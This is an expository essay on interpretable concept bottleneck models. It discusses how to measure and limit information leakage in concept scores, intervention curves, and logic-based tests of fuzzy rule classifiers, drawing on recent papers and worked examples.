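The simplest way to measure leakage is by accuracy. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) subtract the accuracy of the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts from the model's accuracy on the answers. Any positive difference is leakage. The difference is 50 percentage points in the fruit example and 19 for the odd-and-even model. Kalampalikis and colleagues exempt models with a side channel, because these can legitimately do better than their concepts allow.

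A surplus is strong evidence of a leak, but a model can leak without having one. If mistakes about concepts lower a model's accuracy by ten points and leaked information raises it by ten, the surplus is zero. The measure also cannot work where the true concepts already determine the answer. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) found in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* that a predictor given the true attributes of the birds in the CUB photographs identified the species with 100% accuracy, so no model can show a surplus there, however much its scores leak.

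Parisini and colleagues measure the information itself. Their concepts-task leakage score, or CTL, is

CTL = max(0, [I(Ĉ; Y) − I(C; Y)] / H(Y))

averaged over all concepts. Dividing by the uncertainty about the answer puts the result between 0 and 1. A negative difference counts as zero because it is a sign of a badly learned concept, not of a leak. In the fruit example, CTL is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, the highest possible value.

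The interconcept leakage score, or ICL, does the same for pairs of concepts. It compares how much two scores reveal about each other with how much the true concepts do:

ICL = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) / √(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) / √(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ)))

If "ripe" were a second concept with a perfect score, the two scores would share one bit. The "round" score has two bits of uncertainty because it takes four equally likely values, and the "ripe" score has one bit. ICL would therefore be 1/√2, or about 0.71.

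To show that concept accuracy misses leakage, Parisini and colleagues compared two models that both identified every concept correctly in a set of simple coloured shapes. When they replaced all the scores with the true values, one model matched a predictor trained on those values, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. Across eight datasets or dataset variants, CTL's correlation with this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82 for the Oracle Impurity Score, an older measure that trains extra networks to predict each concept from the scores for the others. The older measure also indicated impurity in models that passed on only yes-or-no values, for which CTL and ICL were close to zero.

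The two newer scores also have limits. If red and round always coincide in the data, a redness score carries the same information as a roundness score, and CTL and ICL are both zero. They can also miss information spread over several concepts. Suppose the "round" score also encodes a random bit taken from the background, and the "small" score encodes another bit that matches the first for ripe fruit and differs for unripe fruit. Neither bit is related to ripeness or to the other bit, but comparing the two always reveals ripeness. This example is contrived, and surplus accuracy would expose the leak, but it shows that a low CTL doesn't prove that nothing leaks.

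A more serious problem is that both scores usually treat yes-or-no labels as the full truth about a concept. If ripe fruit is a little rounder than unripe fruit, roundness scores of 0.9 and 0.8 may be accurate, but CTL would still count the difference as leakage because both fruits are labeled "round". Parisini and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They consider scores with an unlimited range too expressive for yes-or-no concepts but arguably suitable for continuous ones. A person could use the knobs to settle the matter by changing a fruit's ripeness while keeping its exact shape and seeing whether the roundness score moved.

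### A model that scores near zero for the wrong reason

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, measured CTL and ICL on pictures of invented robots. The task was to tell two kinds of robot apart by their body parts, following a rule that the researchers had set. The list of concepts was deliberately imperfect. It named only the six types of foot that appeared in the training pictures, while the test pictures had ten. The researchers compared four designs:

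| Model | What it does with concepts | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | gives each concept a single score | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| CEM | gives each concept a list of numbers | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| ProbCBM | treats each concept as a range of likely values | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| ECBM | learns concepts and answers together from one encoding of the image | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

ECBM looks like the cleanest model by far, but until someone corrects a concept, it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. Its concept scores therefore did not need to carry extra information to help predict the answer.

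ECBM's results are very different when researchers measure its internal encoding instead of its scores. Almudévar and colleagues chose properties missing from a model's concept list and measured how much uncertainty about them the encoding removed, beyond what the listed concepts already removed. On Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes, ECBM's encoding removed 47% of the uncertainty about the colours of the floor and walls, compared with 46% for an ordinary network without concepts and 18% for a standard concept bottleneck. This test used different pictures and a different implementation, so the comparison with ECBM's scores is loose, but the result fits Skirzyński and colleagues' explanation.

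A near-zero CTL is therefore reassuring only if the answer comes from the scores. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists CTL and ICL among its measures of faithfulness, but the ECBM example shows why they cannot measure it alone. The table's exact figures also deserve some caution because they come from one training run per model. Parisini and colleagues add that in a design like CEM, where the label predictor takes lists of numbers as input, leakage in the printed scores is a poor guide to leakage in the lists.

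Skirzyński and colleagues also tested whether models rely on extra information in their scores. They replaced some of a model's scores with the model's own yes-or-no verdicts, so that 0.9 became "present". If the answers get worse, the model was using something in the scores besides the verdicts. A label-free bottleneck with concept labels from CLIP lost 11 percentage points of accuracy on the robots whose scores they replaced, while the standard CBM from the table lost none. The standard CBM's CTL of 0.05 shows that its scores contained a little extra information about the answer, but its label predictor evidently didn't use it.

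### Closing the leak

Parisini and colleagues found several causes of leakage that developers can address before changing the design. Raising λ, the weight on concept errors in joint training, reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and training often failed when λ was above about 10. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a label predictor too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9. If the correct rule is complicated and the label predictor can only compute a weighted sum, the encoder learns to distort its scores to compensate. This is a problem for developers who choose weighted sums because people can read them. Parisini and colleagues advise first training a predictor on the true concepts to check whether the list and the predictor are adequate.

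The most direct remedy is to use hard concepts, which means rounding each score to 0 or 1 before the label predictor receives it, as in the fruit example. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on tasks whose concepts were useless by design. Unrounded scores gave high accuracy, which could only come from leakage. Hard concepts lowered accuracy to about 50%, the level expected from useless concepts. When the researchers ran the encoder repeatedly and averaged the results, the leak disappeared only if they rounded each result before averaging.

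Rounding also discards legitimate information about uncertainty and degree, because 0.55 and 0.99 both become 1. And it may not prevent leakage when there are many concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about handwritten digits than the researchers had expected. Each concept shows only which side of a boundary an image lies on, but enough of them together narrow down its position. Parisini and colleagues treat hard models as free of leakage by construction. Their leakage scores are consistent with this, but are computed only for single concepts or pairs.

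In independent training, the label predictor learns from true concept labels, so it never encounters the gap between 0.9 and 0.8 and cannot learn what that gap means. The scores may still contain the leaked information, but the predictor does not learn to use it. Sequential training lacks this protection because the predictor learns from the encoder's actual scores, as it did in the odd-and-even experiment. Independent training also lowers accuracy, as Koh and colleagues' results on the birds showed.

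Almudévar and colleagues instead change what the encoder learns. They add a penalty, known as an information bottleneck, for anything in a concept's representation that the true concept does not explain. In simplified form, their model minimises

error on the answer + β × error on the concepts + γ × Σ(z − t)²

where z is the encoder's output for a concept and t is a fixed target, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The numbers β and γ set how much each part matters. If two round fruits have outputs of 4 and 2 because one is ripe and the other is not, the penalty pulls both towards 3 and the difference disappears. The model also adds random noise to every output, which blurs small differences that remain. The penalty applies to all information outside the concept, including information that has no bearing on the answer. On Shapes3D, a standard bottleneck removed 21% of the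 uncertainty about a scene's orientation, which was irrelevant to the task, and the penalty brought that to zero.

They tested the penalty on five sets of pictures. "Hidden information" below is the average share of uncertainty that a model's encoding removed about relevant properties missing from its concept list:

| Pictures | Hidden information, standard | Hidden information, strong penalty | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, strong penalty |
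|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The penalty removed all the hidden information on the first two sets, where the researchers knew every property that varied. It removed much less on ordinary photographs, and the change on the birds was within the margin of error. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult when pictures vary a lot. Concept accuracy hardly fell, going from 96.3% to 95.8% on the birds.

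On Shapes3D, a weaker penalty cut the hidden information to 2.5%, but the model still identified every object's shape correctly. A design that passes only yes-or-no concept values to its label predictor managed 29.7% on the same task, so the listed concepts can't have been enough. The weakly penalised model had largely stopped storing the colours of the floor and walls, but it must still have been storing the shape, which was the answer to the task. This leak is obvious from the surplus accuracy but barely shows up in the measure of hidden information.

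*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports better results with a similar penalty, which raised the accuracy of both concepts and answers and gave the lowest leakage of the methods compared, even with many concepts removed. But it measured leakage with the Oracle Impurity Score and a related score that Parisini and colleagues found unreliable. Almudévar and colleagues are less critical of the Oracle Impurity Score, which ranked models in much the same order as their own measure of hidden information.

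Kalampalikis and colleagues limit the model's connections to those in a developer's diagram of which concepts may influence which answers. In their clothing example, "T-shirt" depends only on the concept "tops", so extra information in the score for an unrelated concept cannot affect that answer. The score for "tops" could still carry extra information.

When the concept list is incomplete, every effective remedy for leakage lowers accuracy because it removes information the model needs. Almudévar and colleagues accept this and argue that the lower accuracy on Shapes3D shows how much the listed concepts can support, so it is not a defect. Espinosa Zarlenga instead argues that some leakage is necessary for models to be both accurate and open to correction.

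## The view that a concept means what changing it does

Espinosa Zarlenga can accept some leakage because this view judges a score mainly by how changing it affects the model's answer. If someone sets the score for "round" to 0, the apple model should stop answering "apple", just as a person would on learning that the object was flat. If it does, the score works as "round" even if it also carries other information. Matching every label isn't enough, because a score that has no effect on the answer can't help explain it.

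People often want an explanation to show how the answer would change if a concept changed. A radiologist who reads "severe arthritis, because the joint space is narrow" may wonder whether the model would give a milder grade if the value for joint space were set to normal. Koh and colleagues note that a developer can find "narrow joint space" among an ordinary network's internal numbers without learning whether the network's answer depends on it. Changing the value and recomputing the answer gives direct evidence of whether it does.

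### Drawing the curve

Researchers test this with an intervention curve. They measure a model's accuracy on a set of test pictures. They then correct one concept score per picture at a time, setting it to its true value and measuring accuracy after each round, until every concept is corrected. The curve plots accuracy against the number of corrections, and it should rise. If it stays flat although the model was making mistakes, the answers probably come from somewhere other than the concept scores. If it falls, the label predictor may depend on the model's own way of encoding the concepts, as in the knee model that Koh and colleagues trained with λ = 0.01.

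Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, express the benefit as a single number, which they call intervenability:

average of [error(ŷ, y) − error(ŷ′, y)]

Here y is the right answer, ŷ is the model's answer before the change, and ŷ′ is its answer afterwards. A correction that cuts the error from 0.6 to 0.2 contributes 0.4, and one that increases the error contributes a negative amount. Skirzyński and colleagues use accuracy instead of error and limit how many concepts a person may correct, since experts have limited time.

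Laguna and colleagues also apply the test to ordinary networks, which have no concept scores to overwrite. They train a small extra model, called a probe, to predict the concepts from the network's internal numbers. When a person enters new concept values, a search finds internal numbers close to the original ones from which the probe predicts the new values. The rest of the network then uses these numbers to compute a new answer. In their illustration, an edit changes the answer for a picture of a grizzly bear from "otter" to "grizzly bear".

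An intervention curve can show differences that concept accuracy does not. Koh and colleagues replaced the small network that predicted arthritis grades from concepts with a weighted sum. In the independent and sequential models, this left the concept encoder untouched, so concept accuracy could not change, and without corrections the predicted grades were about as accurate as before. But correcting concepts improved the grades less than it had with the network, and the researchers could not explain why.

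The order of corrections also affects the curve. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that halving the error on the bird photographs took 43 corrections in random order but only 12 when people started with the concepts the model was least sure about. Two models' curves are therefore comparable only if the researchers chose the corrections in the same way.

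A curve might also rise because raising scores helps in general, whatever their names. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a control for this. The researchers raised the score of every concept that the labels marked as present, then repeated the test after shuffling which score belonged to which label. Accuracy on the birds was 53.5% with the shuffled labels, far below the result with the correct ones, so the benefit depended on matching names to scores.

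### When "scales" is missing

Espinosa Zarlenga's argument for leakage begins with a model that has to recognise reptiles although nobody put "scales" on its list of concepts. Suppose it must name four equally common animals, and its only concept is "has legs":

| Animal | Has legs (listed) | Has scales (not listed) |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard | yes | yes |
| Salamander | yes | no |
| Snake | no | yes |
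| Earthworm | no | no |

A model given only the true value of "has legs" can separate the lizard and the salamander from the other two, but it can't tell which animal in each pair is the reptile, so it will be right at most half the time, however well it recognises legs. The photograph X holds one more bit of information about the answer Y than the concept C does, so I(Y; X | C) = 1 and the concept set is incomplete.

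Correcting the listed concepts cannot make up for necessary concepts that are missing from the list. *A Closer Look* reports that, on artificial data, correcting every listed concept brought the error to zero when the list was complete but left it at about 13% when half the necessary concepts were missing. On photographs of skin conditions, the error was still around 29% after all corrections.

A developer could add "scales" to the list. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that labels are expensive, that nobody can foresee every concept a future task will need, and that models with automatically generated concept lists still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. If lists are usually incomplete, then by definition a model must usually either lose accuracy or give its label predictor information that the listed concepts don't contain. The claim that developers should choose the extra information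 also depends on a judgement that losing accuracy is highly undesirable, which Espinosa Zarlenga supports with user studies.

### When leakage is benign

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. Both assume that a model's representation of each concept has a part that a correction changes, C̄ᵢ, and a residual part that it leaves unchanged, Rᵢ. R is all the residual parts together.

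Sufficiency means that the residual parts hold all the information about the answer that the listed concepts lack:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

In the animal example, both sides equal one bit if R records whether the animal has scales.

Localisation means that what a concept contributes to the answer is in the part that a correction changes:

I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

The right side is how much information about the answer the true concept adds to the other true concepts. The left side is how much the correctable part adds to everything else in the bottleneck, where Ĉ₋ᵢ stands for the model's representations of the other concepts. "Has legs" adds one bit on the right. If R records only scales, the correctable part also adds one bit on the left, so localisation holds.

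Now suppose R records the animal's name instead. Sufficiency still holds, but the correctable part adds no information, because the name already reveals whether the animal has legs. The label predictor can copy the name from R and ignore the concept. If it does, correcting "has legs" does not change the predicted label.

A correction must also leave the extra information intact. In the earlier fruit example, setting the score for "round" to 1 erases the information about ripeness. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) contrasts this with concept embedding models (CEMs), where a correction replaces one list of numbers with another that can still carry the extra information.

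### Training a model to take corrections

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective. During training, the model sets every listed concept to its true value and measures the error of the resulting answer:

L_int = average error of f(g(x | C := c)) against y

Here g(x | C := c) is the encoder's output after all the corrections. I will call this the full-intervention loss.

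Independent training is an extreme case of it, because there the label predictor learns only from true concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimising this loss maximises sufficiency, given a flexible enough label predictor and a standard error measure called cross-entropy. The lowest loss such a predictor can reach is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The data determine H(Y | C), the uncertainty about Y that remains once the true concepts are known, so training can lower the loss only by storing more useful information in R. In the animal example, the loss is one bit if R is empty and zero if R records whether the animal has scales.

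The loss is also zero if R records the animal's name, so it cannot enforce localisation. The proof assumes that corrections are localised. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that training should still favour the localised solution, because neural networks tend to learn the simpler of two equally good solutions. If the label predictor uses the corrected value of "has legs", the encoder only needs to add whether the animal has scales. If the predictor ignores that value, the encoder must work out a second time whether the animal has legs and store the result somewhere else.

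Espinosa Zarlenga presents this as a hypothesis. It is open to doubt, since ordinary networks learn to name animals directly and "scales" alone may not be easier to learn. In one experiment that supports it, an ordinary network was trained with the full-intervention loss but no separate penalty for concept errors. The network learned to represent 22 bird concepts in the 22 internal numbers chosen for correction, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.81, although the corrections still supplied the true concept values during training.

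Espinosa Zarlenga points out that even benign leakage doesn't guarantee that corrections help, because the label predictor must also use the information properly. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, proves that corrections can do harm even when both conditions hold almost exactly.

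### The right effect from the wrong cue

A correction bypasses the concept encoder, so in a strict bottleneck with every concept corrected, the answer is f(c) and doesn't depend on the photograph. Swapping a roundness detector for a redness detector would leave the right-hand end of the curve unchanged. The swap would show up in the rest of the curve only if the test pictures included things that were round or red but not both.

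Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, looked for wrong cues by covering parts of bird photographs. Covering the part that a concept describes changed the concept's score by 0.113 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while covering a part that belonged to a different concept changed it by 0.107. In one picture the model still predicted the tail colour with the tail hidden, which the researchers attribute to inference from the body or head. A birdwatcher might also infer a hidden tail's colour this way, but would rely mainly on the tail when it was visible.

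That excuse doesn't apply to their artificial pictures, in which the shape in one place gave no clue to the shape in another. A seven-layer model recognised every shape correctly, and covering an unrelated shape changed its scores by only 0.052. But when the researchers searched for the most disruptive changes to the pixels outside a shape, they could change that shape's score by the full range of 1.

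In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2025) covered the relevant parts of a hummingbird, and the scores for several of the affected concepts went up. Two of the four concepts shown were then wrong, but the model still named the species correctly.

Defenders of the view can extend the test by changing the picture, for example by repainting a round object to see whether the score for "round" changes. The intervention curve still shows which concepts matter to the label predictor, and *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* accepts this, though it questions the encoder.

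### Where the expected effect comes from

Espinosa Zarlenga calls a model intervenable if it answers as an expert would when given the true concepts. Most experiments involve no expert and take both the "true" concepts and the right answer from the dataset, so any oddities in its labels become part of the standard for judging the model.

This can go wrong with black terns. Most in the bird photographs have black underparts, but some have white. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the majority's labels, so the value treated as correct for a white-bellied tern is black. *A Closer Look* reports that correcting the concept reduces the error for such birds only if the person enters black. Someone who enters the colour they see may get the wrong species.

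Hidden parts cause a similar problem. Some researchers set a concept to zero when the relevant part of the bird is out of view, as if an unseen black wing were not black. On pictures where the model had already predicted every concept correctly, these "corrections" made the error more than seven times as high. Koh and colleagues avoided this by correcting only the concepts for visible parts, though they still assumed that experts make no mistakes. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that corrections help less when more concept labels are wrong, even if people correct every concept.

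Experts may also disagree about what a correction should do. A doctor who treats swelling as a sign of arthritis expects a higher swelling score to raise the grade, while one who is thinking about causes may expect no change. If the list of concepts is incomplete, it may not be enough to determine what to expect. An expert who knows only that an animal has legs can't say whether it is a lizard or a salamander. A leaky model can identify the animal correctly, and its intervention curve looks better as a result, although no expert could have reached the answer from the listed concepts.

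### Explanations that cover only part of the answer

A side channel makes a model more accurate, but the model's answers may then rest on information that nobody can interpret. Debot and Marra (2025) consider this a drawback in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*. They propose measuring how much a model relies on the side channel and penalising that reliance during training.

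Espinosa Zarlenga replies that partial explanations are still useful. Experts often explain their own decisions only in part, and people can correct a well-trained leaky model through the concepts it does have. When the list of concepts is incomplete, a strict model offers at best the same partial explanation as a leaky one and makes more mistakes.

The two explanations are not quite equivalent, however. When a strict model answers "lizard" and prints "because it has legs", the printed reason covers everything the answer was based on, so a reader can see how weak that reason is. A leaky model may print the same words when the scales determined its answer. That answer is more likely to be right, but the reader can't tell from the explanation that the model used anything besides the legs.

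## The view that logical rules give concepts their meaning

People who read a model's rule draw conclusions beyond what it states. For example, someone who reads "if it is round and small, it is an apple" and then learns that a round object is not an apple will conclude that the object is not small. If the model doesn't work that way, the reader has misunderstood it, even if the scores are accurate and the answer depends strongly on them. Researchers who build models around logic therefore want people to be able to reason from a model's rules as they would from ordinary sentences.

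The case for this view is that understanding a concept involves knowing what follows from it. Anyone who understands "crimson" knows that crimson things are red, and anyone who understands "round" knows that round things are not square. If a model gives a floor tile 0.9 for both "round" and "square", at least one of the scores is misnamed, and a person can tell this without seeing the tile. Alonso, Castiello and Mencar, in *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems*, describe concepts as mental representations that let people draw appropriate inferences about the things they encounter. On this view, a score that supports the wrong inferences doesn't express the concept, even if it fits many examples.

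### Words above, curves below

The view comes from work on fuzzy rule classifiers, which are older than concept bottleneck models and usually take measurements, not photographs, as input. Each word in their rules has a curve that turns a measurement into a truth degree. The curve for "small" might give 0.9 for a fruit 2 cm across, 0.5 at 8 cm and 0.1 at 25 cm.

Such a classifier therefore has two levels. People read the words and rules, while the curves and the arithmetic for "and" determine what the classifier does. Alonso and colleagues point out that, in principle, a developer can attach any word to any curve as long as the same word always gets the same curve. The classifier is understandable only if the two levels match. Fuzzy-logic researchers call this match cointension, adapting the term from Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic. Zadeh used it to mean how closely a model's inputs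 and outputs follow those of the thing it models. Alonso and Mencar, in *Building Cognitive Cities with Explainable Artificial Intelligent Systems*, use it to mean how closely the meaning fixed inside the model matches the meaning a reader infers from its words.

Until about 1990, experts wrote most of the rules by hand, and researchers assumed that people could understand them. Learning algorithms then began to produce rules and curves from data. This made classifiers more accurate, but often no word described the learned curves. Researchers responded by placing constraints on the curves. The curve for a word should reach 1 somewhere, so that the word has at least one perfect example. If two sizes both count as "medium" to some degree, every size between them should count at least as much as the weaker of the two. The curves for "small", "medium" and "large" should come in that order.

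A classifier can meet all these constraints and have only a few short rules, yet still behave differently from what people expect when they read the rules together. Alonso and colleagues therefore add a requirement called the logical view. Because fuzzy rules look like logical statements, the basic laws of logic should apply to them. One such law, modus ponens, lets a reader infer "apple" from "if round, then apple" and "round".

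### Simplify the rules and compare

Mencar, Castiello and Fanelli (2009), in *A Logic-Based Approach for Evaluating Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule-Based Classifiers*, turned this requirement into a test. A direct comparison between a classifier and its readers' understanding would require someone to write down what the readers know, which is difficult. The test relies instead on laws of logic that the researchers expect every reader to accept:

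1. Treat each phrase, such as "the fruit is small", as a plain statement that is either true or false. Each rule becomes a row in a truth table, which lists combinations of true and false statements and the class they lead to.
2. Simplify the table with a variant of the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard method for reducing logical expressions to a shorter equivalent.
3. Turn the simplified table back into fuzzy rules.
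4. Compare the accuracy of the new classifier with that of the original.

The two sets of rules are logically equivalent, so they mean the same thing to a reader. The classifier passes the test if their accuracy is similar. A large difference means that the original classifier depended on something that a logical reading of its rules misses.

Suppose a classifier has two rules for whether a fruit is red inside:

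- If it is round and small, it is red inside.
- If it is round and not small, it is red inside.

A reader will conclude that size doesn't matter and that every round fruit is red inside. The algorithm gets the same result, because "(round and small) or (round and not small)" reduces to "round". Now suppose that the classifier multiplies scores for "and", subtracts from 1 for "not", and answers "red" when either rule exceeds 0.5:

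| Fruit | Round | Small | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Original answer | Simplified rule | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | red | 0.9 | red |
| Orange | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | not red | 0.9 | red |
| Watermelon | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 | red | 0.9 | red |

The original classifier identifies all three fruits correctly, but the simplified one gets oranges wrong. With equal numbers of each fruit, accuracy falls from 100% to 67%. The original classifier identifies oranges by their medium size, which no term in its rules describes. The scores are correct, since an orange is round and neither clearly small nor clearly large. The problem is how the classifier combines them.

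To give the same answers as the original classifier, yes-or-no rules would have to include the missing case explicitly. For fruit with a roundness of 0.9, they would need a rule that fruit scoring between about 0.44 and 0.56 for "small" is not red inside.

### What the benchmark classifiers did

The 2009 paper gives one example of a classifier that passes the test and one of a classifier that fails. Mencar, Castiello and Fanelli (2011), in *Interpretability assessment of fuzzy knowledge bases*, then tested existing classifiers that different learning methods had produced from a well-known benchmark dataset. Some failed even though they counted as interpretable by structural measures, such as the complexity of their rules.

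Castiello, Fanelli and Mencar (2011) applied the approach to classifiers that predict the course of a kidney disease in *Assessment of semantic cointension of fuzzy rule-based classifiers in a medical context*. Their classifiers were also easy to read by structural measures, and they argue that the test adds information because it takes the whole inference process into account.

Developers can also design classifiers to pass the test. *Design of fuzzy rule-based classifiers with semantic cointension* (2011), by the same group, combines a method for extracting rules from data with Espresso, a fast program for simplifying logical expressions. The resulting classifiers had good accuracy and high cointension, and were simple enough to read. *Multi-objective design of highly interpretable fuzzy rule-based classifiers with semantic cointension* (Cannone, Alonso and Magdalena, 2011) uses an evolutionary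 search to optimize accuracy, readability and a score based on the test.

The score may overlap with a simpler measure, the average number of rules active at once. Cannone and colleagues compared the two in *An Empirical Study on Interpretability Indexes through Multi-objective Evolutionary Algorithms* (2011). Reducing the number of active rules also improved the logical score, but improving the score didn't reduce the number of active rules. The orange example suggests a reason for the first result, since both rules were active to the same degree and neither was strong enough to decide the answer as a reader would expect.

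### What logic leaves open

The test can detect a fault only if the test data exposes it. If the data includes no oranges, both fruit classifiers score 100% and the fault stays hidden. If the rules can't be simplified at all, the new classifier passes automatically because it is identical to the old one.

More fundamentally, the test ignores the concepts' names. If someone replaces "round" and "small" with G1 and G2, as in McDermott's exercise, the truth table simplifies in the same way and the accuracies don't change. Passing is therefore evidence about "and", "or" and "not", and about whether people can safely read the scores as yes or no. Mencar and colleagues call the logical view only a partial account of cointension.

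*From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems* (2017) is most sceptical about names. Under the heading "The myth of interpretability", it argues that curves learned from data may not match any meaningful word, let alone one that different users understand in the same way. It adds that a reader may be able to follow each rule but not a large set of them, especially if the rules have different weights.

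The field has not agreed on a semantic test. *Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems* (Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera, 2011) found that most researchers measured interpretability by counting rules, conditions or curves, and that no measure of meaning was widely accepted. *Assessing the Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule Bases* (2025) tested criteria from this literature with users and found that some made rules much easier to interpret in practice, while others mattered less than expected.

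### A new rule for every picture

The fuzzy classifiers in these tests apply the same rules to every input, whereas the Deep Concept Reasoner generates a new rule for each one. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, designed it to avoid a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. A model that reasons from truth degrees alone is often less accurate, while one that reasons from concept embeddings, the longer lists of numbers for each concept, is hard to interpret. If the embedding for "yellow" begins 2.3, 0.3, −3.5, nobody can say what the 2.3 stands for. The Deep Concept Reasoner uses the embeddings to choose the rule and the truth degrees to determine the rule's result.

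For each class, such as "banana", two small neural networks examine the embedding of each concept. One outputs the concept's relevance, r, which is 1 if the concept belongs in the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The other outputs its polarity, p, which is 1 if the rule should require the concept and 0 if it should require its absence. The model then combines these with the truth degree, c:

ℓ = min(max(1 − p, c), max(1 − c, p))

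ŷ = the smallest value of max(1 − r, ℓ) over all concepts

ℓ equals c when p is 1, and 1 − c, the truth degree of "not", when p is 0. A concept with zero relevance always contributes 1, so it can't lower the result. Taking the smallest value is the model's version of "and", one of several that developers use.

The paper's example is a banana, with a rule that requires "yellow" and "not round" and ignores "soft". With less extreme truth degrees than in the original, the calculation looks like this:

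| Concept | Truth degree (c) | Relevance (r) | Polarity (p) | ℓ | max(1 − r, ℓ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Round | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Yellow | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The smallest value is 0.8, so the screen could show "banana (0.8), because not round (0.8) and yellow (0.9)".

During training the concepts compete for relevance, which keeps rules short. By default, the model should select about half of the concepts if they all seem equally relevant, though developers can adjust this. A rule that uses half the concepts is easy to read when there are only three, but some label-free models use thousands. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) reran the Deep Concept Reasoner on a vocabulary of 10,000 concepts and contrasted it with the paper's own method, which favours using few concepts and scaled efficiently to all three datasets tested. Barbiero, Ciravegna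 and colleagues acknowledge that rules can become much more complex when a task needs many concepts, but they consider this rare in practice.

On several tasks the rules matched the known correct ones. In one, the model saw two handwritten digits and had to give their sum, without labels for the individual digits. It was right 97.4% of the time, compared with 97.2% to 98.0% for systems that were given the rules of addition in advance. For a sum of 17, it found that one digit must be 9 and the other 8. Correct rules can still go with wrong concepts, so this doesn't establish what the model's "9" means. For the rules listed, rounding them from fuzzy to yes-or-no changed the answer at most 0.02% of the time.

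They call the model's predictions "semantically-consistent", which is accurate in the sense that the model computes "and" and "not" the same way every time, from named truth degrees, and follows each rule exactly. The claim does not cover how the model chose the rule.

### A rule to fit any answer

Suppose a photograph shows a red apple in front of a banana crate. The truth degrees are correct, with 1 for "round" and 0 for "yellow". But the encoder has also picked up the crate, so the embeddings contain the information "banana". The two networks can then choose the rule "if it is round and not yellow, it is a banana". Both conditions are true, so the result is 1. The screen shows "banana, because round and not yellow", which is the rule the model followed but doesn't mention the crate.

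The networks can choose a rule that gives either answer for any object. If every concept is either fully true or fully false, setting p equal to c for every relevant concept meets every condition, so the answer is "yes". Setting p to the opposite of c for just one relevant concept makes the answer "no". The truth degrees therefore don't constrain the answer unless something limits the choice of rule. The networks could use this freedom only if the embeddings contain information about the answer, and Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues note that embeddings may hold more information than truth degrees.

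Two pictures with the same truth degrees but different answers would be a sign of hidden information. This can happen only if the model uses different rules for different pictures. Higher accuracy than the truth degrees allow would be another sign. The Deep Concept Reasoner's advantage over interpretable models was largest, at up to about 25 percentage points of ROC-AUC, on tasks where the researchers knew that the embeddings held more information. In one task, they trained models on some attributes of celebrities' faces and tested them on a partly different set. Models that used truth degrees did little better than chance, but the Deep Concept Reasoner still did well. The researchers attribute this to its choosing rules from the embeddings alone.

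They present this as a strength, which it is for accuracy. But some of the information behind the answers entered through the choice of rule, where a reader can't see it. The networks may have selected a rule that suited the circumstances, as a shopper judges green bananas and brown ones by different signs, or they may have selected one to fit an answer they had already computed. A reader can't tell which from the printed rule.

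When the concepts fully determine the answer, hiding extra information would help the networks little, and the rules look sound, but the rules given for errors are less reassuring. In one artificial task with three concepts, the correct rules were "all three present" for one class and "all three absent" for the other. When the model wrongly scored the concepts as absent, present and present, it gave the rule "not the first, and the second, and the third" and answered "1". When it scored them as absent, present and absent, it gave the rule "not the first, and the second, and not the third" and answered "0". Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues say that such rules explain the mistakes because they show that the concept scores were wrong. But each rule only repeats the scores and attaches an answer, and it would have fit the input equally well with the other answer attached.

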